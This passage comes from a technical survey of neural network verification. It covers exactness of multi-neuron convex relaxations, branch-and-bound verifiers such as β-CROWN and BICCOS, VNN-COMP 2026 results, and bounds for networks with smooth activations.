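One way back to exactness is to replace the network with an equivalent one that P₁ can handle. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output f on 𝒳. Mao and colleagues append a layer that clips the output to this range:

g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n).

g equals f on 𝒳. The first ReLU minus the second is between 0 and n − m for every value of f that the relaxation allows. These two bounds are linear inequalities on two neurons in the same layer, so P₁ includes them, and its bounds on g are exactly m and n.

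However, the construction uses n as a bias, and n is f* itself. If we guess a value above f*, P₁ can return our guess as the bound. If we guess too low, the new network no longer computes the same function, so a bound on it need not hold for the original. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but finding it this way requires already knowing the answer to the verification problem.

The paper's main text and a poster by Mao and colleagues describe a different rewriting, which copies the input into every hidden layer. This fails for the example above because averaging the runs from 2 and −2 gives a copied input of 0 next to the hidden vector (1, 1), and the later layers still turn (1, 1) into 0. The paper's bound for f₁ and f₂ also applies to the widened network. The theorem still holds because its proof in the appendix uses clipping instead.

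Mao and colleagues present the theorem as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, since Baader and colleagues proved that the latter fail even for the max function. But the two results ask for different things. Baader and colleagues require one network whose bounds are exact on every box, whereas the new theorem fixes the input set first and may use a different network for each set. For a fixed set, much weaker relaxations succeed too. Baader and colleagues themselves show that two nested ReLUs clip exactly under interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each neuron. On the unit square, the network

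1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(max(x₁, x₂)))

computes the maximum. Its inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one lies between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic returns exactly [0, 1].

The max function does separate the relaxations if we ask for exactness on every box. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has one hidden layer, so P₁ is exact for it on any input polytope, while no network for this function is exact on every box under the triangle relaxation. The theorem does not establish whether every piecewise linear function can be rewritten as a single network for which P₁ is exact on every box.

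### The max function without a split

P₁ is far stronger than the max function requires. M₁, which considers one output at a time, is already exact. The first affine map of the max network computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂. On the unit square, these satisfy

0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and −b ≤ a ≤ 1 − b,

which describes a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Let c = ReLU(a). At the four corners, c equals 0, 1, 0 and 0. The convex hull of the points (a, b, c) has the lower sides c ≥ 0 and c ≥ a and the upper sides

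c ≤ 1 − b and c ≤ a + b.

The first upper side is the earlier cut z ≤ 1 − x₂, which makes the bound on the output exact.

The triangle relaxation misses this cut because it uses only the range of a and not the information in b, the value of a stable neuron. k-ReLU is a multi-neuron method that relaxes up to k unstable neurons jointly. This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation for every k, as Mao and colleagues point out.

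The same argument extends to d inputs through nesting:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃, …).

As the inputs range over the box [0, 1]ᵈ, the pair (max(x₁, x₂), x₃) ranges over the whole unit square. The second step, like the first and every later one, therefore starts from a convex set in which every point is reachable. M₁ returns the exact maximum of 1 for any number of inputs, and the number of constraints grows only linearly with d.

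### Splitting into parts that stay convex

When P₁ is not exact for a network on all of 𝒳, splitting 𝒳 restores exactness if each part is a convex polytope and its image after each later affine map is also a convex polytope. If the parts together produce every output that the network can produce on 𝒳, the largest of their P₁ bounds equals f*.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose that P₁ allows exactly the reachable vectors before a ReLU step. After the ReLU and the next affine map, it allows the convex hull of the vectors that are reachable there. If these vectors already form a convex set, the hull adds no vectors, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The set can be non-convex right after the ReLU, as long as the affine map makes it convex. At the output, the reachable set is always convex, because a single number that varies continuously over a polytope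 covers an interval.

In the example with the L, one split at x = 0 is enough. On [0, 2] the hidden vectors are (x, 0), and on [−2, 0] they are (0, −x). Both sets are line segments that do not contain (1, 1), and P₁ returns the true minimum of 1 on each half.

A suitable partition always exists. If every neuron has a fixed sign on a part, the network is affine there and maps convex polytopes to convex polytopes. Splitting by on-off pattern, as for the linear relaxation, therefore meets the condition with finitely many parts. But the condition can also hold on parts where neurons switch on or off, so P₁ may need far fewer parts, and it needs only one for the max function.

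Mao and colleagues describe the condition as necessary and sufficient, which is true if the later layers can be anything. When a part produces a non-convex set of hidden vectors, the convex hull contains a vector that no input produces, and some choice of later layers has its maximum there. But for a particular network, P₁ can be exact without the condition. Suppose the second hidden layer passes p and q through unchanged and the output is p + q. The hidden vectors still form the L, but the maximum of p + q is 2 on both the L and its convex hull, so P₁ is exact without a split.

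A loose bound on one part also doesn't affect the final result if it is at or below f*, which the network attains on some other part. A verifier that splits until every part meets the condition could therefore do much unnecessary work.

The paper's partitioning algorithm computes the set of vectors that each part produces at every layer and splits the part whenever that set is not convex. By the time it reaches the last layer, it has already computed the network's exact output range, so the P₁ bounds it then calculates add no information. Mao and colleagues say that dividing sets into convex polytopes and merging redundant ones can each take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

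### Counting the parts

Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by their partition complexity, which is the largest number of subproblems a method may have to solve to get exact bounds. This number can be infinite. For example, suppose we split the unit square into boxes and apply interval arithmetic to the max network. A box of height b in the top right corner gives an upper bound of 1 + b, which is above the true maximum of 1 however small the box is.

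They prove that branch-and-bound with P₁ never has a higher partition complexity than branch-and-bound with a single-neuron relaxation. With P₁, the procedure stops splitting a part as soon as the part meets the convexity condition, whereas with a single-neuron relaxation it continues until every neuron on the part is stable. The convexity condition always holds once every neuron is stable, so P₁ never needs more splits than the single-neuron relaxation and may need fewer.

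An ordinary verifier would also stop when its bound is good enough, which can change the comparison. Contrary to the main text, a single-neuron verifier does not always have to enumerate every on-off pattern to get exact bounds. For the toy network ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), the triangle bound is exact before any split, even though the two neurons have different patterns on either side of s = 0. The theorem shows that multi-neuron relaxations never need more subproblems than single-neuron ones. The poster's stronger claim, that they need strictly fewer for every problem, fails for a network with no unstable neurons, because both methods then need only one.

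For the maximum of d inputs, the paper reports that splitting with the triangle bound takes 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts to become exact, while P₁ needs only one. The nested network has d − 1 unstable neurons and 2ᵈ⁻¹ on-off patterns. Splitting on the first neuron decides whether x₁ or x₂ is larger, which leaves a maximum of d − 1 inputs in each half. The triangle bound is not exact on either half, so both need further splits, until every on-off pattern has its own part.

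This difference also depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the verifier starts with the last neuron instead, which compares x_d with the maximum of all the other inputs. Where x_d is larger, the output is x_d and its bound of 1 is exact, so that part needs no further splits even though the earlier neurons are still unstable. In the other part, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs. Continuing backwards gives d parts in total.

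| Inputs | P₁ | Triangle, last neuron first | Triangle, first neuron first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 524,288 |

The exponential count is correct for partition complexity, which assumes the worst order. But a verifier that chooses its splits well and stops when a bound is exact can avoid it, so the example does not prove that single-neuron verifiers need exponential time on the max function.

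Fewer subproblems also don't necessarily mean a shorter runtime, according to the poster. A single P₁ problem can be hard to solve, as in the largest-cut network. Verifiers that use multi-neuron bounds therefore compute only some of them. For instance, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons and generates multi-neuron bounds only for those.

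### Why an exact convex program can still exist

The poster concludes that convex relaxations cannot be complete verifiers even with arbitrary computational resources. Taken literally, this would contradict the completely positive program, which is convex and returns f* for ReLU networks of any depth.

The theorem covers only relaxations whose constraints each span at most a fixed fraction α < 1 of the layers, and it assumes that only neuron values pass from one window to the next. The completely positive program satisfies neither assumption. Its matrix has an entry for the product of any two variables, however far apart their layers, and every feasible matrix is an average of complete runs. In the L example, the hidden vector (1, 1) can therefore occur only with the average output of the runs that produce it, which is 2. Inserting identity layers enlarges the matrix but does not remove this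 restriction.

P_L is exact for the same reason. Mao and colleagues describe the step from α < 1 to α = 1 as a hard threshold. But P_L does not make verification easy, because computing the convex hull of all complete runs is as hard as the original problem.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large the gap is on a given trained network. It guarantees that every relaxation of this kind fails on some network, which the proof builds around an unreachable point that the relaxation wrongly allows. On other networks, such points may have little effect on the output, or the margin may be large enough to certify the property anyway.

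## Branch-and-bound verifiers for ReLU networks in practice

Some networks need splitting even with the best layerwise relaxation, and that relaxation takes too long to compute for wide layers. Practical verifiers therefore bound each part with a relaxation that is much faster to compute, although they then need more parts. For ReLU networks, they usually split on one unstable neuron at a time, which guarantees an answer after finitely many steps.

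### The search step by step

Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier complete verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of branch-and-bound. They differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and how they choose the next split. A typical verifier now works like this:

1. Look for a counterexample by gradient ascent on the output. If some input gives a positive output, stop, because the property is false.
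2. Compute an interval for every pre-activation and an upper bound on the output over the whole input set. If the bound is at most 0, stop, because the property is true.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and make two parts. In the "on" part, y ≥ 0 and z = y. In the "off" part, y ≤ 0 and z = 0.
4. Bound the output on each part. Discard the part if its bound is at most 0, since it cannot contain a counterexample. Otherwise keep it, and run the network on the input where the relaxation reaches its bound, in case that input is a counterexample.
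5. Take one of the remaining parts and return to step 3.

If no parts remain, every allowed input lies in a part that the verifier has certified, so the property holds.

Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input intervals works well on small problems but is too slow or ineffective for high-dimensional inputs and convolutional networks. Their rule instead estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would tighten the bound, and splits the one with the highest estimate. In some cases their methods were almost a hundred times faster than the previous best.

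The order in which the verifier visits the parts matters less. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), Zhou, Brix and colleagues point out that ordinary branch-and-bound passes no information from one part to another. So to prove a property, it has to certify the same parts whatever order it visits them in.

### Why the search must end

Suppose N neurons are unstable on the whole input set. Each split fixes the sign of one of them, so each part results from at most N splits. The search therefore ends with at most 2ᴺ parts, or 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 counting those it split along the way.

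Once every sign on a part is fixed, the network is linear there. As in the proof for one hidden layer, a linear program then finds the exact maximum, with three possible results:

- The program has no solution. No input produces this combination of signs, so the verifier discards the part.
- The maximum is at most 0, which certifies the part.
- The maximum is positive. The solution is a real input of the network, so it is a counterexample.

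The argument doesn't carry over to smooth activations, which have no finite list of linear cases.

### How the margin affects the number of parts

Most searches end long before they reach 2ᴺ parts, because many parts have a good enough bound while some of their neurons are still unstable. The margin strongly affects how early this happens.

For example, let a network add up ten copies of the max network, each with its own two inputs in [0, 1]. The true maximum is 10, and the triangle relaxation gives 15. Splitting the unstable neuron in one copy lowers that copy's bound from 1.5 to 1 on both sides and doesn't change the others. To prove that the output is at most T, the verifier has to split 2(15 − T) neurons on every path, which gives the following numbers of parts:

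| Claim to prove | Splits on each path | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Output ≤ 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Output ≤ 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Output ≤ 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Output ≤ 12 | 6 | 64 |
| Output ≤ 11 | 8 | 256 |
| Output ≤ 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Lowering the threshold by 1 multiplies the number of parts by four. This exponential growth comes from the method. The problem itself is easy, because the ten copies don't interact and can be maximised separately.

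### Bound propagation in place of linear programs

Linear programs are slow, and their solvers make poor use of graphics processors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replaced most of them with bound propagation. This method starts from the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden activations, and works backwards. It replaces each unstable activation with a linear function of its pre-activation y:

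- If the activation has a positive coefficient, the method uses the upper side of the triangle, u(y − l)/(u − l).
- If the coefficient is negative, it uses αy, where α can be any number between 0 and 1.

It then writes y in terms of the layer before and repeats the step until only the inputs are left. The result is a linear function aᵀx + b that is at least as large as the network's output everywhere in 𝒳. On a box of radius ε around x̄, the maximum of this function is

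aᵀx̄ + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The calculation resembles a backward pass through the network, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, and gradient steps can improve the choice. The same calculation gives the intervals of the hidden neurons, so the verifier can optimise them together with the final bound. A linear program keeps the intervals fixed, so its bound can be looser than the one from optimised bound propagation, as Xu and colleagues show.

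The verifier was about 30 times faster than basic branch-and-bound with linear programs and up to 3 times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

### Contradictory sign choices

After a split on a neuron's sign, bound propagation uses the right linear formula for that neuron but still maximises over the whole input box, including inputs where the neuron has the other sign. This can prevent the search from ever finishing.

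Take the network 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1]. Its true maximum is 0, and the task is to prove that the output is at most 0.25. The first bound is 0.5, so the verifier has to split. Fixing both signs gives four cases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Inputs with these signs | Output | Maximum over [−1, 1] | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | −x | 1 | 0 |
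| on | on | x ≥ 0.5 | x − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | none | 2x − 1 | 1 | – |

The sign choices in the last row contradict each other, since x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. Bound propagation doesn't detect this and returns 1, even though the part contains no inputs. The part in the second row does contain inputs, but its bound comes from x = −1, which is not one of them. Even if the verifier reuses the first bound of 0.5 for both parts, it cannot certify them, and it has no neurons left to split.

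Xu and colleagues conclude that branch-and-bound with bound propagation alone is incomplete, because it never checks whether a part is empty. They restore completeness by solving a linear program only when necessary, which is when every sign on a part is fixed and the bound is still too high. In the example, solving the linear program shows that the last part is empty and that the maximum in the second row is 0.

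β-CROWN, a later method, builds the sign constraints into bound propagation itself. If a neuron is on, then y ≥ 0, so adding βy to the upper bound keeps it valid on that part for any β ≥ 0. If the neuron is off, the method subtracts βy instead. In the second row, the bound becomes −x + βx, and β = 1 lowers it to 0. In the last row, subtracting 2x from 2x − 1 leaves −1, which is enough to discard the part. Larger multipliers on both constraints push this bound down without limit, which shows that the part is empty.

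When all signs are fixed, the best multipliers give the exact maximum on the part, by linear programming duality, but gradient steps only approach these multipliers. With β = 0.99, the bound in the second row is 0.01, which proves that the output is at most 0.25 but not that it is at most 0. Proving a property with no margin may therefore still require solving a linear program.

### Tighter bounds and cuts

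A tighter relaxation can replace many splits. In the sum of ten max networks, adding the cut z ≤ 1 − x₂ for each copy lowers the first bound from 15 to 10, so one part gives the bound that otherwise requires 1,024 parts. MN-BaB, which Ferrari and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses multi-neuron bounds inside branch-and-bound for this reason. But these bounds take longer to compute, so the verifier processes fewer parts in the same time.

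Another source of cuts is mixed-integer programming. Each unstable neuron gets a switch δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Besides z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, the constraints are

z ≤ uδ and z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints give the triangle relaxation again. GCP-CROWN takes cuts on the switches and the neuron values from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to bound propagation. Zhou and colleagues report that this works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not find any cuts before time runs out.

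Their own method, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has certified the part where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

This cut doesn't help in the same search tree. The inequality already holds where neuron 1 is on, and where neuron 1 is off it only requires neuron 3 to be on, a split the verifier has already made. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still certify the part. If the sign of neuron 3 alone is enough, the cut becomes δ₃ = 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on everywhere else. With N unstable neurons, a cut on k of them rules out 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ sign combinations, so each neuron that BICCOS drops doubles that number.

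BICCOS also starts several small search trees with different first splits, because a cut from one tree can help in the others. It then continues with only one tree. It visits parts with few splits first, since these give the shortest cuts.

Unlike the cuts in earlier sections, inferred cuts can remove real runs of the network. For example, the cut δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1 removes every run in which both neurons are off. This is safe because the verifier has already shown that none of those runs is a counterexample.

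The table gives the share of images that each method certified and its average time per image. The table's upper limit is the share of images for which no attack succeeded. The allowed change was 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues stopped most methods after 200 seconds per image but allowed MN-BaB 600.

| Network | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
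| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s | – | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 75.5%, 13.4 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s | 42.5%, 68.3 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 49.0%, 8.9 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.5%, 4.8 s | 35.0%, 140.3 s | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 48.5%, 10.3 s | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s | – | 49.0%, 10.1 s | 54.5%, 17.8 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 15.5 s | – | 59.5%, 19.3 s | 62.5%, 13.6 s | 84.0% |
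| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 28.9 s | – | 67.0%, 31.6 s | 70.0%, 16.3 s | 78.5% |

BICCOS left between 1% and 4.5% of the images undecided on the first three networks, 10.5% on CNN-B-Adv, and more than 20% on CIFAR-100. MN-BaB certified fewer images than β-CROWN on both networks where a comparison is possible, despite its longer time limit. The average times are harder to compare, because a method that certifies more of the difficult images also spends longer on them.

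Shortening the cuts seems to matter more than searching several trees. On CNN-B-Adv, inferred cuts with shortening certified 52.0%, and adding the extra trees raised this to 52.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the final 54.5% to the extra trees, but in their detailed results this figure comes from an automatic setting that can also use cuts from the mixed-integer solver.

### Semidefinite tightness at low cost

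Splitting helps less when a large input set makes many neurons unstable. Chiu and colleagues show this for inputs in a ball, which limits the total squared change rather than the change in each coordinate. Ordinary bound propagation first encloses the ball in a box whose corners, in n dimensions, are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Relaxing each ReLU over a box can give a loose bound on a ball. For example, a sum of 100 ReLUs, each with its own input, has a maximum of 10 on the ball of radius 1 around zero, reached when every input is 0.1. On the box, where each input x lies in [−1, 1], each ReLU is at most x/2 + 1/2, so the sum is at most 50 plus half the sum of the inputs. The inputs sum to at most 10 on the ball, so the bound is 55.

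Nearly all of the error comes from the constant 50, which allows every ReLU to exceed x/2 by 1/2 at the same time. The excess is |x|/2, and the absolute values add up to at most 10 on the ball, so the total excess is at most 5. Replacing 50 with 5 makes the bound exactly 10.

SDP-CROWN does this for general layers. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and uses the semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant. It adds only one parameter per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite relaxation of n neurons needs a matrix with n² entries. The new bound can be up to √n times tighter.

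Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. It certified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds per image, without splitting. Bound propagation without splitting (α-CROWN) certified 2.5%, β-CROWN 5.0% and BICCOS 6.0%, at up to 289 seconds per image. Even multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, a crude method that takes almost no time, certified 47.5%. On this network, the choice of relaxation mattered far more than splitting or cuts. SDP-CROWN's advantage is specific to ball-shaped input sets, because a box-shaped set needs no enclosing box.

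### What NP-completeness means for verification

Deciding whether some allowed input gives a positive output is NP-complete. It is in NP because a list of signs for the unstable neurons can serve as a short proof, and one linear program can check whether an input with those signs gives a positive output. Deciding whether no such input exists is co-NP-complete. No general way to prove this briefly is known, and the list of certified parts can be exponentially long.

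Verification is NP-hard, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. The proof reduces 3-SAT to verification. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false".

Give each variable an input xᵢ in [0, 1], where 1 stands for true, and write the condition "xᵢ is false" as 1 − xᵢ. For a clause with conditions t₁, t₂ and t₃, the neuron

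ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, provided that all inputs are 0 or 1. To penalise other inputs, use xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. With C clauses, let the output be

1/2 − (sum of the clause terms) − C × (sum of the penalties).

The penalties are large enough that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The worst-case value f* is therefore 1/2 minus the smallest number of unsatisfied clauses. This value is 1/2 if the formula can be satisfied and at most −1/2 if it cannot. Verification is thus NP-hard even for one hidden layer and a margin of 1/2, and so is approximating f* with an error below 1/2.

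This concerns the worst case as networks grow. It doesn't mean that a typical trained network is hard to verify, or that a verifier has to examine all 2ᴺ sign combinations. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be easy to verify when small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 such networks with up to 100 variables. Four tools decided all of them with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

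The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network computes its function. Another competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites existing networks so that some stable neurons become unstable. The rewritten networks compute the same functions but are harder to verify.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual comparison of verifiers on the same queries and on computers of equal cost. In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Those who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours for all its queries.

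The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation, neuron splitting and cuts, including those from BICCOS. It proved 1,982 properties, found 1,182 counterexamples, and gave no correct answer for the other 209 queries (6.2%). Vibecheck, which came second, decided 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks. The table shows a selection, with average time limits where the limits are not stated individually:

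| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per query | Queries | Undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text classification) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 0% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 0% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 11.5% |
| CORA (small images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 180 | 15.6% |
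| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 20% |
| Certified training | – | 6 min | 60 | 36.7% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 38.5% |

α,β-CROWN decided every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The safeNLP queries, which involve networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, make up almost a third of the total. Without them, the undecided share rises to 9.1%.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries change only one pixel, which leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain functions other than ReLU. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. However, it also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the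 transformer benchmark contains few unsafe queries that could reveal such errors.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for counterexamples and then uses bound propagation without splitting. Of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved, SuperSimple proved 54 of 139 on ACAS Xu, 161 of 418 on safeNLP, and 120 of 121 on a malware classification benchmark, where splitting was almost unnecessary.

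The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, removed images that basic bound propagation can certify, so the undecided shares would be lower on ordinary test images. Progress on the remaining queries has been slow. α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties on CIFAR-100 and 139 on TinyImageNet in 2026. Zhou and colleagues reported 125 and 140 for BICCOS on the 2024 versions, though the queries are not exactly the same and the earlier runs had twice as much time.

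Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, ran a larger test with an ordinary sample and a longer time limit. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (4.99%), with rates from 1.32% to 14.33% depending on the network.

Even a few undecided queries can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and 6.58% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28% and 14.33% timeouts, which gives a range from 60.28% to 74.61%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wider one could be more robust.

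Small networks can also require very large searches. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which tests the stability of neural controllers, uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 queries, while no other tool decided more than nine. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, which collects published results, covers a benchmark from the same family. It lists 142 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN on 40 verified properties. Clip-and-Verify, a method from December 2025, needed 5.3 million in its most thorough setting, and the listed time fell from 115 to 84 seconds.

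Fewer subproblems do not always save time. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* shows that, on a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the same setting reduced the number of subproblems from 4.4 million to 2.1 million but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A lighter setting needed 2.3 million subproblems and took 1,166 seconds.

### Why these tools do not compute f*

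In the competition, a verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a close estimate of f*. This matches most uses of verification, in which people want to know whether a property holds.

The search discards every part with a bound of at most 0, however loose, so a finished proof shows only that f* ≤ 0. The verifier also stops as soon as it finds a counterexample, even though other inputs may give a much larger output. Inferred cuts may remove the worst-case input, so when they are used, even the bounds on the remaining parts give little information about f*.

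To compute f*, a verifier can use the highest output found so far as its threshold and continue until no part has a larger bound. It must then split every part whose bound is above f*, so a wide margin no longer shortens the search. For the sum of ten max networks, four parts are enough to prove that the output is at most 14, but finding the maximum, which is 10, takes all 1,024. With exact linear programs, this longer search also ends with at most 2ᴺ final parts and returns f* exactly.

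## Networks with smooth activations

A ReLU verifier needs only finitely many splits because a ReLU is linear on either side of its switching point. Sigmoid and tanh, two common S-shaped activations, curve on every interval, however short, so a linear relaxation of one of these neurons always has some error. The same holds for products of two variables, which occur in transformers and in LSTMs (recurrent networks with a memory), because a product becomes linear only when one of its factors is fixed.

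### The error of a chord

Take an activation σ on an interval [a, b] of width h, and draw the chord between the two ends of its graph. For a point y in between, choose the number K so that

σ(t) − chord(t) − K(t − a)(b − t)

is zero at t = y. This function is also zero at a and b. A smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative that vanishes somewhere between them, say at ξ, which gives K = −σ″(ξ)/2. The chord's error at y is therefore half of |σ″(ξ)| times (y − a)(b − y). That product is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so

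error ≤ (h²/8) × max |σ″|.

The second derivative of tanh has a maximum magnitude of about 0.77, reached where tanh y = ±1/√3, so the error on an interval of width h is at most 0.096h². The bound is 0.012h² for sigmoid, 0.1h² for GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 0.125h² for sine. Halving the interval cuts each bound to a quarter, but no finite number of halvings brings it to zero.

Where the curve bends only one way, the chord bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. If the interval contains the inflection point of tanh, the chord may cross the curve. Shifting the chord up and down by the error limit still gives valid upper and lower bounds, so the tightest convex set around the graph is at most twice that limit in height.

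For a product xy on a rectangle with sides a and b, the tightest convex relaxation differs from the true product by at most ab/4. Halving one side of the rectangle halves this error. Halving both sides reduces it to a quarter but creates four parts.

### A bound that approaches the maximum without reaching it

Consider the network tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) for x in [0, 2]. Its maximum is about 0.3003, at x ≈ 1.061. Both neurons operate where the curve bends downwards, so the curve itself is the upper side of the tightest convex set and the chord is the lower side. The relaxation can give the first neuron its true value but lower the second to its chord. With equal parts, the bounds are as follows:

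| Parts | Width h for the second neuron | Bound | Gap | Limit 0.096h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3820 | 0.0817 | 0.0962 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3117 | 0.0114 | 0.0241 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.3039 | 0.0036 | 0.0060 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.3015 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.3006 | 0.00036 | 0.00038 |

Splitting into four parts is enough to prove that the output is at most 0.31, and sixteen parts are enough to prove that it is at most 0.301, but no finite number is enough to prove that it is at most f*. Even a split exactly at the maximum would not prove this, because the chord on either side has a different slope from the curve at that point, and the relaxed output rises above f* right next to it.

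A convex relaxation can be exact without splitting even when the activations are curved. For example, the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x) on [−1, 0] has its maximum, f* = 2 tanh(½) ≈ 0.924, at x = −½. The first neuron's input lies in [0, 1], where tanh is concave, so the tangent at ½ bounds the neuron's output from above. The second neuron's input lies in [−1, 0], where tanh is convex, so the tangent at −½ bounds its output from below. The two tangents have the same slope, so their difference is a constant upper bound on the network, equal to f*.

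If every neuron's interval on a part has width at most h, the errors add up through the weights to at most a constant times h². The bounds therefore come within any chosen tolerance of f* as h shrinks. As in the general branch-and-bound argument, this settles a property in finite time if the margin is positive.

The number of pieces needed for a smooth neuron depends on the margin, whereas a ReLU never needs more than two. For a tanh neuron whose input covers an interval of length 4, reducing the chord error to 0.001 takes 40 pieces, and reducing it another hundredfold takes 400. Splitting ten such neurons uniformly into 40 pieces each gives up to 40¹⁰ parts, about 10¹⁶, compared with at most 1,024 for ten ReLUs.

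### When the margin is zero

Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide every such query exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(1 + ReLU(x)) is decidable if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open. The equivalence is for networks that may use all four activations, so verifying networks that use only tanh might be easier.

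Macintyre and Wilkie showed that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about numbers and their exponentials, is true. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026), Berarducci and Gallinaro also assume the conjecture and derive this result from a simple set of axioms. For a bounded input set, only the case f* = 0 is difficult, because converging upper and lower bounds decide all other cases.

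Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, remove this obstacle by defining a version of the problem with a tolerance δ. For the threshold 0, the verifier must report a possible violation if f* ≥ −δ and safety if f* < −2δ. Between the two, either answer is acceptable. A safe network with a margin below δ therefore gets a warning, much like the near-counterexamples that Charon returns. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that the version with a tolerance is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and many other activations, even when no layer has more than six neurons.

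### How GenBaB splits and bounds

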